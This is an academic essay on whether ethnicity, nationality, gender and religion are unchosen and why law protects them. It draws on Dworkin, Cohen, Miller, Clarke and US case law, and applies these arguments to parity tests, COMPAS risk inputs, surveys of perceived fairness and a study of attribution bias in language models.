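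The poorest 1% of Germans had incomes of about $2,200 a year each, and only about 40% of people in China had more than that. Incomes in India ranged from about $250 for the poorest 1% to $7,000 for the richest 1%, and in the United States from $2,500 to $180,000. Milanovic concluded that effort can have only a limited effect on a person's position in the global income distribution, because no one person can raise their country's average income.

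The remaining 27% to 34% includes the effects of parents' income, gender, race and good fortune as well as effort, so the share due to unchosen circumstances is probably higher than the share due to country. However, Milanovic sorted people by where they live, not by citizenship or place of birth. He considered this a small difference because about 97% of people lived in the country of their birth. Shachar's 97% is a separate figure about how people became citizens, but both figures suggest that few people change country.

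The figures are also from 2008, and inequality between countries has fallen since the end of the last century. Using another measure, the Theil index, Milanovic found that differences between countries made up 81% of global inequality in 1988 and 70% in 2008. In *The present and future of global inequality*, Crespo Cuaresma, Kharas and Suman (2026) report a further decline, using consumption instead of income, and project that inequality within countries will account for more than half of the total by the mid-2030s. However, in a post for Manchester's Global Development Institute, Paul and Sumner find that inequality between countries stopped falling in about 2015 and that, without China and India, it rose between 1990 and 2024. Either way, differences between countries will probably remain a large source of income inequality for a long time. In VoxEU's *Income inequality and citizenship*,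 Milanovic wrote that even a century of much faster growth in poor countries would not eliminate the income advantage of being a citizen of a rich one.

In *Against Global Egalitarianism*, the philosopher David Miller (2005) accepts that hardly anyone is responsible for their nationality but denies that inequality between nations is therefore unjust. He argues that people who call nationality "morally arbitrary" confuse the claim that people are not responsible for their nationality with the claim that it should not affect how anyone treats them. The first claim does not imply the second, because nobody is responsible for being born with a disability, yet almost everyone thinks that disabled people should get extra resources because of it.

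*In Defence of Cosmopolitanism* (Knight, 2011) replies that luck egalitarians object to unequal advantage, not to different treatment. A disabled person gets a wheelchair so that they do not end up worse off than others, which is what luck egalitarians want. Treating people differently by nationality would be parallel only if it made people in poor countries as well off as people in rich ones, and it does the opposite. Knight's reply succeeds against the disability example, but it doesn't show that nationality is irrelevant to what people owe one another, and Miller argues separately that it is relevant.

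That argument concerns responsibility. Suppose all nations start with equal resources, and one invests in industry while another prefers to limit growth and protect its forests. After 30 years the first is richer. To restore equality, someone would have to keep transferring money from the first to the second, and neither nation would live with the results of its own decisions. One transfer per generation would not be enough, because children come of age every year. Miller concludes that strict equality of opportunity across the world would leave nations nothing important to decide.

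Critics object that Miller's argument makes people bear the consequences of decisions made before they were born, an objection that is hard for a luck egalitarian to answer. A girl born in the second country did not vote for the forests. Her country's right to govern itself may be a good reason to accept that she is poorer than a girl in the first country, but her poverty still does not result from her choices. The argument is best understood as a reason to value something else alongside equality, and it does not show that nationality is chosen.

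Some people choose a new nationality through naturalisation, often after years of residence, a language test and a fee. But a state has to admit them and then accept their application, and someone whose application fails keeps their old nationality without choosing to. Shachar would give long-term residents a stronger claim to citizenship. Rorotoko describes the proposal as *jus nexi*, citizenship based on a person's actual connection to a country.

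A more basic difficulty with using Milanovic's estimate to support parity in lending or hiring is that it compares people in different countries, while a bank in Vienna compares people who all live in Austria. A Bangladeshi citizen who applies there for a loan has already moved, probably by choice, and may be much better off than she would have been in Bangladesh. If the bank is more likely to reject her than an Austrian with the same income and savings, she has a complaint about the bank. The global gap between Austrians and Bangladeshis is a separate and much larger inequality, and the people who suffer most from it never apply to the bank.

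### Gender

Forms often record sex at birth and gender identity under one heading. Sex at birth is unchosen. Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman or neither, and people do not generally experience it as a choice. Many transgender people describe having recognised their gender identity, sometimes after years of trying to ignore it. Researchers disagree about what causes gender identity, but the luck argument does not depend on which of them is right, because children choose neither their hormones nor their upbringing.

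Transition and disclosure, by contrast, are deliberate acts, usually done with some knowledge of the risks. Someone may change their name, clothes, legal documents or body, and may decide whom to tell. If the only question were whether a person could have done otherwise, a transgender woman who loses work after transitioning would resemble Dworkin's gambler, who takes a known risk and loses.

The comparison fails because the gambler could have kept the money and been as well off as before, while the transgender worker could have kept her job only by hiding her identity, perhaps for the rest of her life. People who are not transgender do not have to choose between those losses. Her position is closer to that of the farmer who must risk either frost or flood. It was bad luck that she had to suffer one of the losses, even though she chose which one.

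An act can express an identity that the person did not choose. A left-handed boy chooses which hand to write with, but he did not choose to find the left one natural. He could use his right, and teachers in many schools once forced such children to do so. If his school marks him down for smudged ink, it would be odd to tell him that the low marks reflect his choices. Cohen's idea that choice comes in degrees fits such cases well. The more a person would have to give up to act differently, the less their disadvantage reflects genuine choice.

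The same reasoning applies only partly to the gaps in pay and promotion between women and men. Some of these gaps arise because employers treat women worse than men with the same record, which women don't choose. Others follow from decisions such as working part time after having a child. A luck egalitarian would want to know what other options the woman had, what she would have had to give up for them, and whether the child's father faced the same options. An employer's records contain her reduced hours but not this information.

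### Religion

Children do not choose the religion their parents raise them in, but many later leave it. Pew Research Center's *Around the World, Many People Are Leaving Their Childhood Religions*, published in 2025, draws on surveys of nearly 80,000 adults in 36 countries. Interviewers asked people what religion, if any, they were raised in and what religion they have now. The answers differed for half of South Korean adults, 36% of Dutch adults, 28% of Americans and 21% of Brazilians. In India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand, at least 95% of adults still belonged to their childhood religious group.

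Most of those who switched had given up religion. In Italy, more than 28 people had left religion for every person who had acquired one after growing up without it. The figures exclude moves within a religion, such as from Catholic to Protestant, so they understate how many people have changed their beliefs. The surveyed countries are not representative of the world, since Christianity is or was a predominant religion in 25 of them. Worldwide, switching is less common. Pew Research Center's *Globally, 1 in 10 adults under 55 have left their childhood religion* gives a figure of only 1% for Hindus.

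These numbers show that religion is not fixed at birth in the way ancestry is, but they are a poor measure of how free people are to leave. Nearly everyone in a country may stay because they are convinced, because their families would disown them, or because the law discourages conversion, as it does in several Indian states. Leaving also depends partly on circumstances such as when someone was born and how long they stayed at school. In the Netherlands, 42% of people with higher education had switched, against 29% of people with less. In Colombia, 34% of adults under 35 had switched, against 14% of those aged 50 and over.

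The fact that beliefs change does not show that people choose them. The philosopher Peter Jones argued in 1994 that choosing a belief is unlike choosing a holiday. I can decide to go to France instead of buying a boat, but I cannot decide to believe that New York is in Canada. McGann, who defends a version of this view, adds an argument from Bernard Williams. If I could acquire a belief at will, I would know that I could have acquired it whether or not it was true, so I could hardly regard it as a belief about the world. Converts usually say that they came to see the truth, not that they compared two religions and preferred one.

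People have some indirect control over what they believe. Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted faith to behave as if they had it, by taking holy water and having masses said. Someone can also read only the books that support what they hope is true. Over ten years such choices may shape what a person believes, even though they could never have changed their mind just by deciding to.

#### Who should bear the costs of belief

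Much of the debate concerns whether society should exempt believers from rules that make their religion harder to practise. British law once required everyone on a motorcycle to wear a crash helmet, which a Sikh in a turban cannot do. A judge, Lord Widgery, rejected the Sikhs' complaint on the ground that nobody has to ride a motorcycle. Brian Barry defended the same general position in *Culture and Equality* (2001), arguing that a Sikh and a non-Sikh have the same opportunity to ride, and the Sikh's beliefs lead him not to take it. Barry thought this quite different from being unable to drive because of a physical disability, because disabled people would rather be without the limitation, whereas believers embrace the religion that imposes theirs.

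McGann challenges the contrast between deafness and religion. Many deaf people do not regard deafness as a misfortune, and some deaf couples have hoped for deaf children. They regret living in a society that arranges communication for people who hear. A Sikh can likewise be glad to be a Sikh and still regret that the police will not let him wear a turban. People can therefore regard a disadvantage as bad luck without thinking the same of the attribute that exposes them to it.

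Jones makes this more exact by distinguishing the burdens of a belief from its consequences. A burden is something the belief itself requires. A Jew who thinks it wrong to eat pork would refuse it in any society and does not think his life would be better with it. A consequence results from the belief together with an arrangement that other people have made. If a country bans the slaughter of conscious animals, some Jews and Muslims there will have to go without meat, although their religion permits it.

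The distinction applies to automated hiring. Suppose a shop uses software that rejects anyone who is unavailable on Saturdays. An observant Jewish applicant gives up Saturday work because of her religion, which is a burden of her belief. Losing the job is a consequence, because it results from the shop scheduling shifts on Saturdays. If the shop defines a qualified applicant as one who can work every day, a perfect predictor will correctly reject her. Whether she has a complaint depends on whether the shop could reasonably have arranged its shifts differently, which the predictor's accuracy does not settle.

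#### Expensive tastes and convictions

Dworkin's view that people should pay for their own expensive tastes (preferences that cost more than average to satisfy) supports Barry's position. Most egalitarians accept this for tastes people cultivated on purpose, but they disagree about tastes people could not help acquiring. One of McGann's examples is a woman whose parents encouraged her to ride horses from an early age and who now enjoys nothing else as much.

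Cohen thought such people could have a claim. In his 1989 article he imagined Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing. Fishing is cheap, so Fred does it all the time, while Paul cannot afford a camera. Paul hates fishing and could not have helped hating it. Cohen saw no reason why Paul should be worse off than Fred just because his hobby is more expensive. He later clarified that the question is whether Paul is responsible for photography being expensive, not whether he is responsible for loving it. Paul is not responsible for the expense, since he does not set the price of cameras.

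Cohen's revision matters for religion because it focuses on how expensive a belief is to hold rather than on the belief itself. He also came to think that it can be unreasonable to expect people to give up a taste because it is expensive if it reflects their judgment about what is worthwhile, even if they cultivated it on purpose. Religious convictions fit that description better than hobbies do.

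Upbringing further complicates the question of whether religion is unchosen. According to a review in New Left Review, Cohen attended a leftist Jewish primary school in Montreal, where he studied the history of the class struggle in Yiddish. In a later book he imagined twins separated at birth, one raised to be a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. When they meet, each can see that they would have had the other's faith if they had had the other's upbringing. Neither chose to be in that position, but each still believes for reasons that seem good to them, so neither is likely to describe the faith itself as bad luck.

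People usually object to subsidising expensive tastes because it takes resources from everyone else. Suppose Smith and Jones share $100, and Smith wants something that costs $60 while Jones is happy with something that costs $40. If each gets exactly what they need, Smith could later switch to the cheaper thing, but Jones could never afford the more expensive one. McGann accepts this objection but argues that it does not apply to most religious exemptions. A Sikh who asks to join the police in a turban wants the same access to jobs as everyone else, not a larger share of money. On this view, an egalitarian need not subsidise kosher meat, because meat is not a basic good that everyone has a claim to. But an egalitarian should be concerned when a dress code keeps believers out of work.

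Barry could answer that a motorcyclist who longs to feel the wind in his hair also loses something under the helmet law. McGann responds that expense is the wrong sort of reason to change a conviction. He imagines a secular pacifist who can afford university only by accepting a military scholarship. The scholarship is open to him, but he would have to betray his principles to take it, and he would lose self-respect in a way that someone who gives up horse riding would not. This example supports taking serious convictions into account, whether or not they are religious, and it works equally well for convictions that a person freely adopted as an adult. It is therefore less useful for showing that religion is unchosen, though McGann's conclusion does not depend on that claim.

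Religious converts are a harder case for luck egalitarians. Quong, in *Equality, Responsibility, and Culture*, argues that under Dworkin's theory, people whose difficulties result from voluntarily changing their religion have no claim of justice to accommodation. A woman might convert to Islam at thirty, knowing that some local employers avoid hiring Muslims. She could have foreseen the lost interviews and declined to convert, so by the usual definition those losses are bad option luck. Her neighbour, who grew up Muslim, loses the same interviews through brute luck, but few people would think the employers had wronged only the neighbour.

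Knight grants that people may be responsible for a religious belief if, for example, they sought out holy texts. But he argues that the belief justifies inequality only through its effects on conduct, such as how hard someone works. If the convert works as hard as before, her new faith should not affect what she gets. This seems right, but it requires a rule about which consequences of a choice a person must bear. Foreseeability alone does not provide that rule, because a convert can foresee hostile employers just as someone who works less can foresee a smaller income.

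### Whether anyone is lucky in their parents

A more philosophical objection to treating ethnicity as luck draws on Saul Kripke's argument, made in the 1970s, that nobody could have had different parents. A child of other parents might have had my name and lived in my house, but it would have been someone else. If Kripke was right, a Red woman whose parents are both Red could not have been born to Blue parents, so her ancestry was not a matter of chance for her. The terms "natural lottery" and "birthright lottery" wrongly suggest that people existed first and then received their parents at random.

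Thomas Nagel used the term "constitutive luck" for luck in the kind of person one is. The objection is that some of what the term covers is not luck, because luck requires that things could have gone differently for the same person.

One response is that luck egalitarianism does not depend on chance. By "luck", its proponents mostly mean whatever a person is not responsible for. A Red woman is not responsible for her ancestry, whether or not she could have had another, just as nobody is responsible for two being even. This response is adequate, but it gives up the picture of a lottery that assigns people their ancestry, which did much to make the principle attractive.

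The Red woman could not have had other parents, but she could have had the same parents in a town where employers treated Reds and Blues alike. She would have been the same person with better prospects. Her good or bad luck lies in the advantages attached to being Red, which could have been different. This view avoids an unwelcome implication of the lottery picture, that a Red person ought to regard being Red as a misfortune. She can complain about employers and schools without wishing she were someone else, much as the Sikh can complain about the police.

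The puzzle affects the four attributes unequally. If people could only have come from the egg and sperm that produced them, they could not have had other ancestors, and perhaps not other sex chromosomes. They could easily have had another nationality, since their parents might have emigrated a year earlier. Each of Cohen's twins could have had the other's religion. The reply that the luck lies in the advantages attached to these attributes works for all four, because it compares the same person under better and worse social arrangements.

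That reply also limits which inequalities count. If schools in Red districts have less money, a Red child is denied a good education that different arrangements would have provided. If Reds on average prefer outdoor work because of traditions they value, and fewer of them apply for office jobs as a result, it is less clear that they are worse off. Anyone who calls the resulting gap bad luck has to show that these Reds are worse off and that they lacked comparable access to the alternatives.

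The table sets out where this leaves each attribute.

| | Is having it a choice? | Is keeping it a choice? | Is its social cost a choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | Ancestry is not. The recorded label depends partly on self-description and on official categories. | People can stop identifying with a group, but others may go on treating them as members. | No. Some people can avoid it by passing, usually at a price. |
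| Nationality | No for the roughly 97% who are citizens by birthright. Yes, in part, for those who naturalise. | Only in part, since a new citizenship needs another state's consent. | Not for individuals. Miller holds that nations may still live with the results of their own decisions. |
| Gender | Sex at birth is not, and gender identity is generally not. | Transition and disclosure are chosen acts, but they may express an unchosen identity. | No. Concealment can replace one cost with another. |
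| Religion | Upbringing is not. Adult conversion is partly voluntary. | Many people leave, but nobody can drop a belief just because it is expensive. | Disputed. Barry leaves the cost with believers, while Jones separates what a belief demands from what other people's rules add. |

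## Whether being unchosen is why an attribute is protected

Nobody chooses their eye colour, yet no fairness test compares brown-eyed people with blue-eyed people. So even if people do not choose their ethnicity or gender, legislators may have protected these attributes for some other reason. The argument for parity uses a general principle about luck to justify equal outcomes across a few particular groups. If something other than luck explains why those groups are protected, the argument is incomplete without it.

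Legislators do not protect unchosen traits in general, and they do protect some traits that people take on or can give up. We would expect the opposite if they protected traits because people do not choose them.

### Unchosen traits without protection, and chosen traits with it

*Against Immutability* (Clarke, 2015) lists the traits that American employment laws covered at the time. The table sorts some of these traits, and a few unprotected ones, by whether people choose them.

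| | Protected by a federal, state or local law | Generally unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly unchosen | Race, sex, national origin, age, genetic information | Intelligence, looks, eye colour |
| Chosen, or open to change | Religion, pregnancy, union membership, military service, marital status (New York), smoking (Kentucky) | Work experience, hobbies |

There are local exceptions, such as Washington, D.C., which protects personal appearance.

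A defender of the luck explanation can account for some of the chosen traits. Nobody can drop a religious belief at will, and employers who reject pregnant applicants put women at a disadvantage that men do not face, even if the pregnancies were planned. Union membership and military service are harder to explain, since adults usually join knowing what they are doing. Legislators presumably protect union members so that workers can bargain together, and soldiers so that people will keep volunteering, rather than to compensate either group for bad luck.

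Luck egalitarians can easily explain why eye colour is unprotected. Blue-eyed people are not worse off for having blue eyes, so there is nothing to correct. They have more difficulty explaining why intelligence and looks are unprotected, because both can affect a person's career. The usual answer is that intelligence is relevant to many jobs and race is not. John Hart Ely, a constitutional scholar whom Clarke quotes, replied: "At that point there's not much left of the immutability theory, is there?" If relevance is what matters, an employer who rejects people for an irrelevant trait treats them badly whether or not they chose it.

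Ely's reply needs a small qualification, because how easily people can change an attribute affects how much a rule harms them. Suppose one employer rejects everyone with green eyes and another rejects everyone with green shoelaces. Both rules are silly, but applicants can avoid the second by changing their laces. Richard Thompson Ford, a legal scholar, defends giving weight to this difference on practical grounds, arguing that an employee who can easily avoid a harm has a weaker case for limiting the employer's freedom. But the harm is small because new laces cost almost nothing, and it would be just as small if a flatmate, rather than the applicant, had chosen the green ones.

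### Accidents of birth in American constitutional law

The luck explanation has gained its greatest official acceptance in American constitutional law. The Fourteenth Amendment guarantees everyone "the equal protection of the laws". Courts usually accept a statute that treats groups differently if the government has a rational reason for it, but they demand a much stronger justification for a few "suspect" classifications, such as race. In the 1970s the Supreme Court considered whether sex was one of them.

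Under the military benefits rules challenged in *Frontiero v. Richardson* (1973), a serviceman could claim his wife as a dependant whatever her income, while a servicewoman had to show that her husband relied on her for more than half of his support. Justice William Brennan wrote that sex, like race and national origin, is determined "solely by the accident of birth". He thought that special burdens on one sex therefore violated the principle that "legal burdens should bear some relationship to individual responsibility". He took the principle from *Weber v. Aetna Casualty & Surety Co.* (1972), in which children were denied benefits after their father's death because their parents had not been married. The Court had called it unjust to punish children for what their parents did.

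Clarke calls this reasoning a limited version of luck egalitarianism. But Brennan's opinion gives the luck explanation less support than the quotations suggest. Only three other justices joined it, so it lacked a majority. Three more agreed with the result but thought it too early to decide whether sex was a suspect classification, partly because the states were considering an Equal Rights Amendment. Brennan also needed a second condition, relevance, to explain why intelligence and physical disability were not suspect. He wrote that sex differs from them because it frequently has no bearing on a person's ability.

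In later cases the Court treated lack of choice as neither sufficient nor necessary for an attribute to be suspect. It declined to treat age as suspect in 1976, when it upheld compulsory retirement for police officers at fifty, and did the same for intellectual disability in 1985. Yet in 1977 it treated foreign citizenship as suspect, although some foreigners can naturalise. Sex at birth is also unchosen, but in *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026) the Court held that Title IX, the federal law on sex discrimination in education, allows schools to define girls' and boys' sports teams by biological sex.

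Even a judge who accepted Brennan's principle would have no reason to require parity. Brennan objected to a rule that burdened people because of their sex, and the employer with the perfect predictor applies no rule about colour.

### Traits that people should not have to change

The accident-of-birth reasoning did little to protect gay men and lesbians. In the 1980s and 1990s, most courts that considered the question upheld laws and policies that disadvantaged them, partly because the courts regarded homosexuality as a form of behaviour. Judge William Norris proposed a different test in 1989, in the case of a soldier whom the army would not re-enlist because he was gay. He counted a trait as immutable if it is so central to a person's identity that the government should not penalise them for refusing to change it, however easy the change might be. He pointed out that racial discrimination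 would not become constitutional even if medical science found a cheap and painless way to change skin colour.

His example is awkward for the luck explanation. Once the treatment exists, people who stay black do so partly by choice, so on Cohen's definition their disadvantage is no longer wholly involuntary. A luck egalitarian could answer that white people do not have to alter their bodies to get fair treatment, so black people face a worse set of options, like the transgender worker who can keep her job only by hiding her identity. This answer is sound, but it depends on the judgment that nobody should have to make such a change, the same judgment that Norris's test requires.

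Many lower courts adopted the test in cases about same-sex marriage, which meant they did not have to decide where sexual orientation comes from or whether everyone experiences it the same way. When the Supreme Court called sexual orientation immutable in 2015, it cited a brief led by the American Psychological Association. The brief reported a survey in which 5% of gay men and 16% of lesbians said they had a fair amount or a great deal of choice about their sexuality. Under Norris's test, a court does not have to consider whether those people are protected, as it would if it protected only unchosen traits.

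Clarke objects that the newer test replaces one contestable judgment with another. Norris himself wrote that nobody could seriously argue that burglars deserve special protection, so courts still have to decide which choices are respectable. The test also fails to protect people who do not value the trait that others reject them for. Most people would change their weight if they could, so a fat applicant can hardly argue that weight is central to who they are.

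That applicant may do no better under the older test, because many judges think people become obese through their own habits. In 2012 a federal court in New York held that obesity was not a disability unless it resulted from a physiological disorder. Under that rule, if an employer rejected two equally heavy applicants out of the same prejudice, only the one whose obesity resulted from such a disorder would have a claim. A strict luck egalitarian might accept this distinction, but the employer treated both applicants alike, and the cause of their weight seems irrelevant to whether the employer was entitled to reject them.

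### Socially salient groups

The main rival explanation is that legislators protect traits that define socially salient groups. In *Born Free and Equal?* (2014), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen uses this idea to define discrimination. He calls a group socially salient if being seen as a member affects how people interact across a wide range of social settings. Ethnicity and gender can affect whom people hire, befriend, marry and trust, while eye colour rarely does. This explanation applies whether or not members chose to belong. A convert to Islam and someone who grew up Muslim belong to the same salient group, so both are protected.

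Clarke reaches a similar position about employment discrimination law. She thinks it should target systemic bias, meaning bias built into institutions and widespread enough to limit people's opportunities substantially. A man who loses his job because he reminds his employer of a hated stepfather is unlikely to face that prejudice again, whereas a woman may face sex discrimination in one workplace after another.

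A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose an applicant has a 20% chance of an offer from any unprejudiced employer and applies to ten employers at random. The chance of getting at least one offer is

1 − (1 − 0.20)^10 = 89%

If one employer in 100 automatically rejects men who look like his stepfather, the chance of an offer per application falls from 20% to 19.8%, and the overall chance is still 89%. If half of all employers automatically reject Muslims, a Muslim's chance per application falls to 10%, and the overall chance is

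1 − (1 − 0.10)^10 = 65%

The Muslim loses far more than the man, even though the Muslim may be a convert and the man did not choose his face. The calculation also leaves out how widespread bias reinforces itself. Clarke mentions that such bias can discourage people from pursuing opportunities and spread from employment into housing, education and politics.

An Oregon appeals court applied a version of this idea in a 1998 case about insurance benefits for same-sex couples. It held that the test was whether people had historically regarded a trait as defining a distinct group and had subjected that group to prejudice or stereotyping. Few other courts have defined immutability this way.

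Salience does not explain every protected trait either. In 2008 Congress banned genetic discrimination in employment, although people with a particular gene were not a recognised social group. Senator Carl Levin defended the bill with an argument from luck, saying that we are born with our DNA and have no choice about it. Clarke can accommodate this law because she includes biases that might become systemic, and some supporters of the ban feared that genetic testing would create a new underclass. This is reasonable, but it requires legislators to predict which groups will become salient.

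Salience is also not enough to determine which decisions are unfair. People with criminal records form a salient group, and many people think employers are sometimes right to reject them. Clarke would let employers reject them when there is an adequate business reason that the employers can show. She also warns that racial inequality may be impossible to address while employers routinely turn away people with records. This is a strong reason to examine hiring rules that exclude them, whether or not the applicants were to blame for their convictions.

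Salience still explains better than luck why researchers compare applicants by ethnicity and not by eye colour. That weakens the argument for parity, because people can accept this explanation without believing that unchosen disadvantage is unjust.

### A luck egalitarian defence of the list

Luck egalitarians can reply that salience is itself bad luck. A Red woman did not choose to live in a society where people treat Reds badly. Legislators cannot correct every unchosen disadvantage, so they concentrate on those that are largest and easiest to verify. An official can usually find out whether someone is a woman or was born abroad, but not how much of an applicant's shyness came from their genes. On this account, the list of protected attributes is a practical rule for applying the luck principle, so it can include some chosen attributes and omit some unchosen ones.

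The reply handles many of the counterexamples well. Eye colour is not protected because it causes no significant disadvantage. Differences in talent cause a great deal of disadvantage, but a luck egalitarian can correct for them through taxes rather than by making talent a protected attribute. Religion is protected because believers do not control how others respond to them, regardless of how much they chose their beliefs.

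The omission of parental income is harder to explain this way. Children do not choose their parents' income, and wealthier families pass on many advantages, including better schools and useful contacts. Tax records would often make parental income easier to verify than ethnicity. If legislators had picked the largest and most verifiable forms of bad luck, parental income should have been among the first they chose, but none of the federal employment statutes that Clarke cites covers it.

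A luck egalitarian can say that family wealth ought to be on the list of protected attributes. That position is consistent, but it proposes changing the list and no longer explains the one we have. A parity test based on ethnicity, religion, nationality and gender would also apply the principle only partly, because an employer could hire Blues and Reds at the same rate while hiring almost entirely from the richest families in each group.

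### Family, friends and neighbourhood in COMPAS

Binns draws a similar conclusion from COMPAS. The tool left out race but used information about defendants' families, social circles and neighbourhoods, such as whether a parent had ever been arrested. These inputs correlate with race in the United States. Binns argues that, even apart from this correlation, they are objectionable to the extent that they do not result from a defendant's choices, so a white defendant whose father went to prison has the same complaint as a black one.

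A parity test can miss that complaint. Suppose 100 Blue and 100 Red defendants come before a court, and 30 in each group have a parent with a criminal record. If the court detains exactly those 60 people, it detains 30% of each group and satisfies statistical parity. A luck egalitarian would still object on behalf of all 60, since each is in jail because of a parent's record. Now suppose the court considers only offences that defendants freely chose to commit, and therefore detains 20 Blues and 30 Reds. The court violates statistical parity, but a luck egalitarian who believes the choices were free has no objection.

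Choice is not always a good reason to hold an input against someone, either. Binns gives the example of a person who stays in a high-crime neighbourhood to improve it. Like Agnes, who ran into the burning house, this person chose to act for other people's benefit. Binns suggests that people may deserve protection from the bad consequences of such choices, so a developer could not simply delete the unchosen items from the questionnaire and keep the rest.

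Deleting unchosen attributes might also leave little to predict with, because even a defendant's own record depends partly on where the police patrol, and a job applicant's qualifications depend partly on talent and schooling. Luck egalitarians can limit this loss by allowing other values to count, as Cohen did. Doctors isolate patients with dangerous infections for everyone's safety, and most people think those patients are owed decent conditions in return. A court might likewise use a defendant's background to protect the public, if the gain in safety were large enough, while the state compensated those it detained. This would be a much larger reform than equalising detention rates between races.

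Binns quotes a different objection to profiling from Lippert-Rasmussen. Statistical facts about a group are often facts about how other people have chosen to act. If racial profiling helps the police to predict crime, this may be partly because of what the white majority does or fails to do. Before people use such a statistic, we should therefore ask whether they can justify making it true. Because this objection concerns the choices of those who benefit from the pattern, it applies even when defendants are fully responsible for their own conduct.

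### What people think is fair to use

Surveys can show whether ordinary people share the luck principle, but not whether it is correct. In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) asked 576 Americans about a computer program that helps judges in Broward County, Florida, decide which defendants to release on bail. Of the respondents, 196 were workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the other 380 roughly matched the population in sex, education and politics. Each respondent rated how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information from the COMPAS questionnaire, on a seven-point scale. The table gives the results for the Mechanical Turk workers.

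| Information about the defendant | Average rating (7 = most fair) | Share who called it fair |
|---|---|---|
| Current charges | 6.38 | 95% |
| Own criminal history | 6.37 | 94% |
| Substance abuse | 4.84 | 68% |
| Stability of work and housing | 4.49 | 62% |
| Personality | 3.87 | 46% |
| Attitudes to crime | 3.63 | 40% |
| Safety of neighbourhood | 3.14 | 30% |
| Criminal history of family and friends | 2.78 | 26% |
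| Social life and free time | 2.70 | 23% |
| Education and behaviour at school | 2.70 | 21% |

This ranking only partly fits the luck principle. Consistent with it, respondents accepted the use of a defendant's own conduct and mostly rejected the use of relatives and neighbourhoods. But they objected slightly more to school records and leisure, over which defendants had at least some control, than to the criminal history of family and friends.

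The researchers also asked about eight properties that might explain the ratings. One, volitionality, came directly from luck egalitarianism. Respondents rated how far they agreed that a person can change the attribute "by making a choice or decision". The others were relevance, reliability, privacy, whether the attribute causes the outcome, whether using it creates a vicious cycle, whether using it harms protected groups, and whether membership in a protected group causes it.

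A regression then estimated how each property affected the odds that a respondent would call an input fair, holding the other properties constant. Each extra point of volitionality multiplied the odds by 1.18, and each extra point of relevance multiplied them by 2.47. If a respondent had a 50% probability of answering "fair", one more point of volitionality would raise it to 54%, and one more point of relevance would raise it to 71%. Moving from 1 to 7 on the scale multiplies the odds by about 2.7 (1.18^6) for volitionality and about 227 (2.47^6) for relevance.

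People therefore gave some weight to choice but far more to relevance, as Ely would have expected. The comparison may understate the importance of choice, because the survey asked whether defendants can change something now. Nobody can change an old conviction, but a luck egalitarian would count it as chosen if the defendant chose to commit the crime. None of the ten inputs was a protected attribute, so the survey is only indirect evidence about why people object to the use of race or gender.

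*Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review that covers six studies of inputs, provides more direct evidence. It reports that respondents thought it more unfair to use race and political affiliation than to use age and health status. People can change their political affiliation but not their age, so the ranking does not follow the distinction between luck and choice.

Economic experiments test the principle with real money. In one published in 2013, Alexander Cappelen and colleagues let participants choose between safe and risky options, then had people decide whether to redistribute the earnings. Most favoured some redistribution. Many were more willing to even out earnings between two people who had taken the same gamble with different results than between two people who had made different choices. Most luck egalitarians would leave both differences alone, since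 a lost gamble is bad option luck, so many participants drew the line between luck and choice in a different place from Dworkin.

### Biased judgments about what people chose

Applying the luck principle requires judging what was chosen, and people disagree widely about this. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that agreement about volitionality, on a scale from 0 to 1, was below 0.5 for all ten inputs. Yet a single statistical model predicted about 88% of the Mechanical Turk workers' fairness judgments from their ratings of the eight properties. The researchers concluded that people reason in much the same way about fairness and disagree mainly about the facts. If so, better evidence about what defendants can control might settle many disputes.

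The influence could also run the other way, with people first deciding that someone is to blame and then concluding that the person had a choice. Respondents rated the properties much the same whether or not the survey also asked about fairness. This suggests that the fairness question did not distort their answers, but they may have made moral judgments without being asked. Clarke cites psychological research in which observers attributed more control to people they had already judged to be at fault. In one study, participants blamed a student whom they had watched receive electric shocks.

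Language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, can show biases of this kind too. Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Talent or Luck?*, gave three of them short descriptions of people who succeeded or failed at something, such as a mathematics competition or a programming class. Each model chose among four explanations: effort, ability, the difficulty of the task, and luck. The researchers wrote 400 templates covering ten areas of life and varied the names and identities to produce about 140,000 prompts. They then compared results by gender, race, religion and nationality, using the score

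d = (p_effort + p_ability) − (p_difficulty + p_luck)

where each p is the probability the model assigned to that explanation. A positive score means that the model attributed the result mainly to the person, and a negative score means that it attributed the result mainly to circumstances.

The scores varied with the person's identity even when the event was the same, and the largest differences were between men and women. The models often attributed failures by Russian, French, German, Japanese and Korean people to a lack of effort or ability. When a prompt described two people who had both succeeded, one model, Qwen-32B, tended to attribute the success of East Asian people to external causes. The researchers conclude that marginalised groups get less credit for success and more blame for failure, but their detailed results are less uniform. For example, the models attributed outcomes to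 the person more often for Asian, Middle Eastern and Hispanic women than for men from the same groups. All three models are far behind the leading systems of late 2026, which may behave differently.

The score has a more basic limitation for luck egalitarians because it combines effort with ability. Suppose a model attributes one student's result 50% to effort and 10% to ability, and another's 10% to effort and 50% to ability. Both students get d = 0.2, but a luck egalitarian who regards talent as unchosen would say that the first mostly earned the result and the second was mostly lucky. The researchers acknowledge that separating controllable from uncontrollable causes might reveal further bias.

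These results are a reason for caution about applying luck egalitarianism case by case. Suppose an admissions office used a language model to estimate how much of each applicant's poor record was due to bad luck, and gave extra credit accordingly. If the model attributed more to bad luck for Blues than for Reds with the same histories, the Reds would get less credit. A fixed list of protected attributes avoids this because nobody has to judge how hard each applicant tried. But an office that relied only on the list would give no credit to a Blue applicant whose parents were poor.

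## From luck between individuals to equality between groups

Luck egalitarians ask whether one person is worse off than another for reasons the worse-off person did not choose. A parity test shows whether two groups got jobs at the same rate, but not which members got them or why. Moving from injustice between individuals to injustice between groups therefore requires a separate argument.

In *Equality, pluralism, universality*, a review of the field, the political theorist Anne Phillips complains that work on distributing goods between individuals has been "relatively indifferent to the group nature of contemporary inequality". She also criticizes work on the oppression of groups for paying little attention to economic resources.

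### Equal averages and unequal people

Suppose 100 Blues and 100 Reds apply for jobs, and half of each group was born rich and half poor. The employer hires as follows.

| | Blue, born rich | Blue, born poor | Red, born rich | Red, born poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Hired | 45 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
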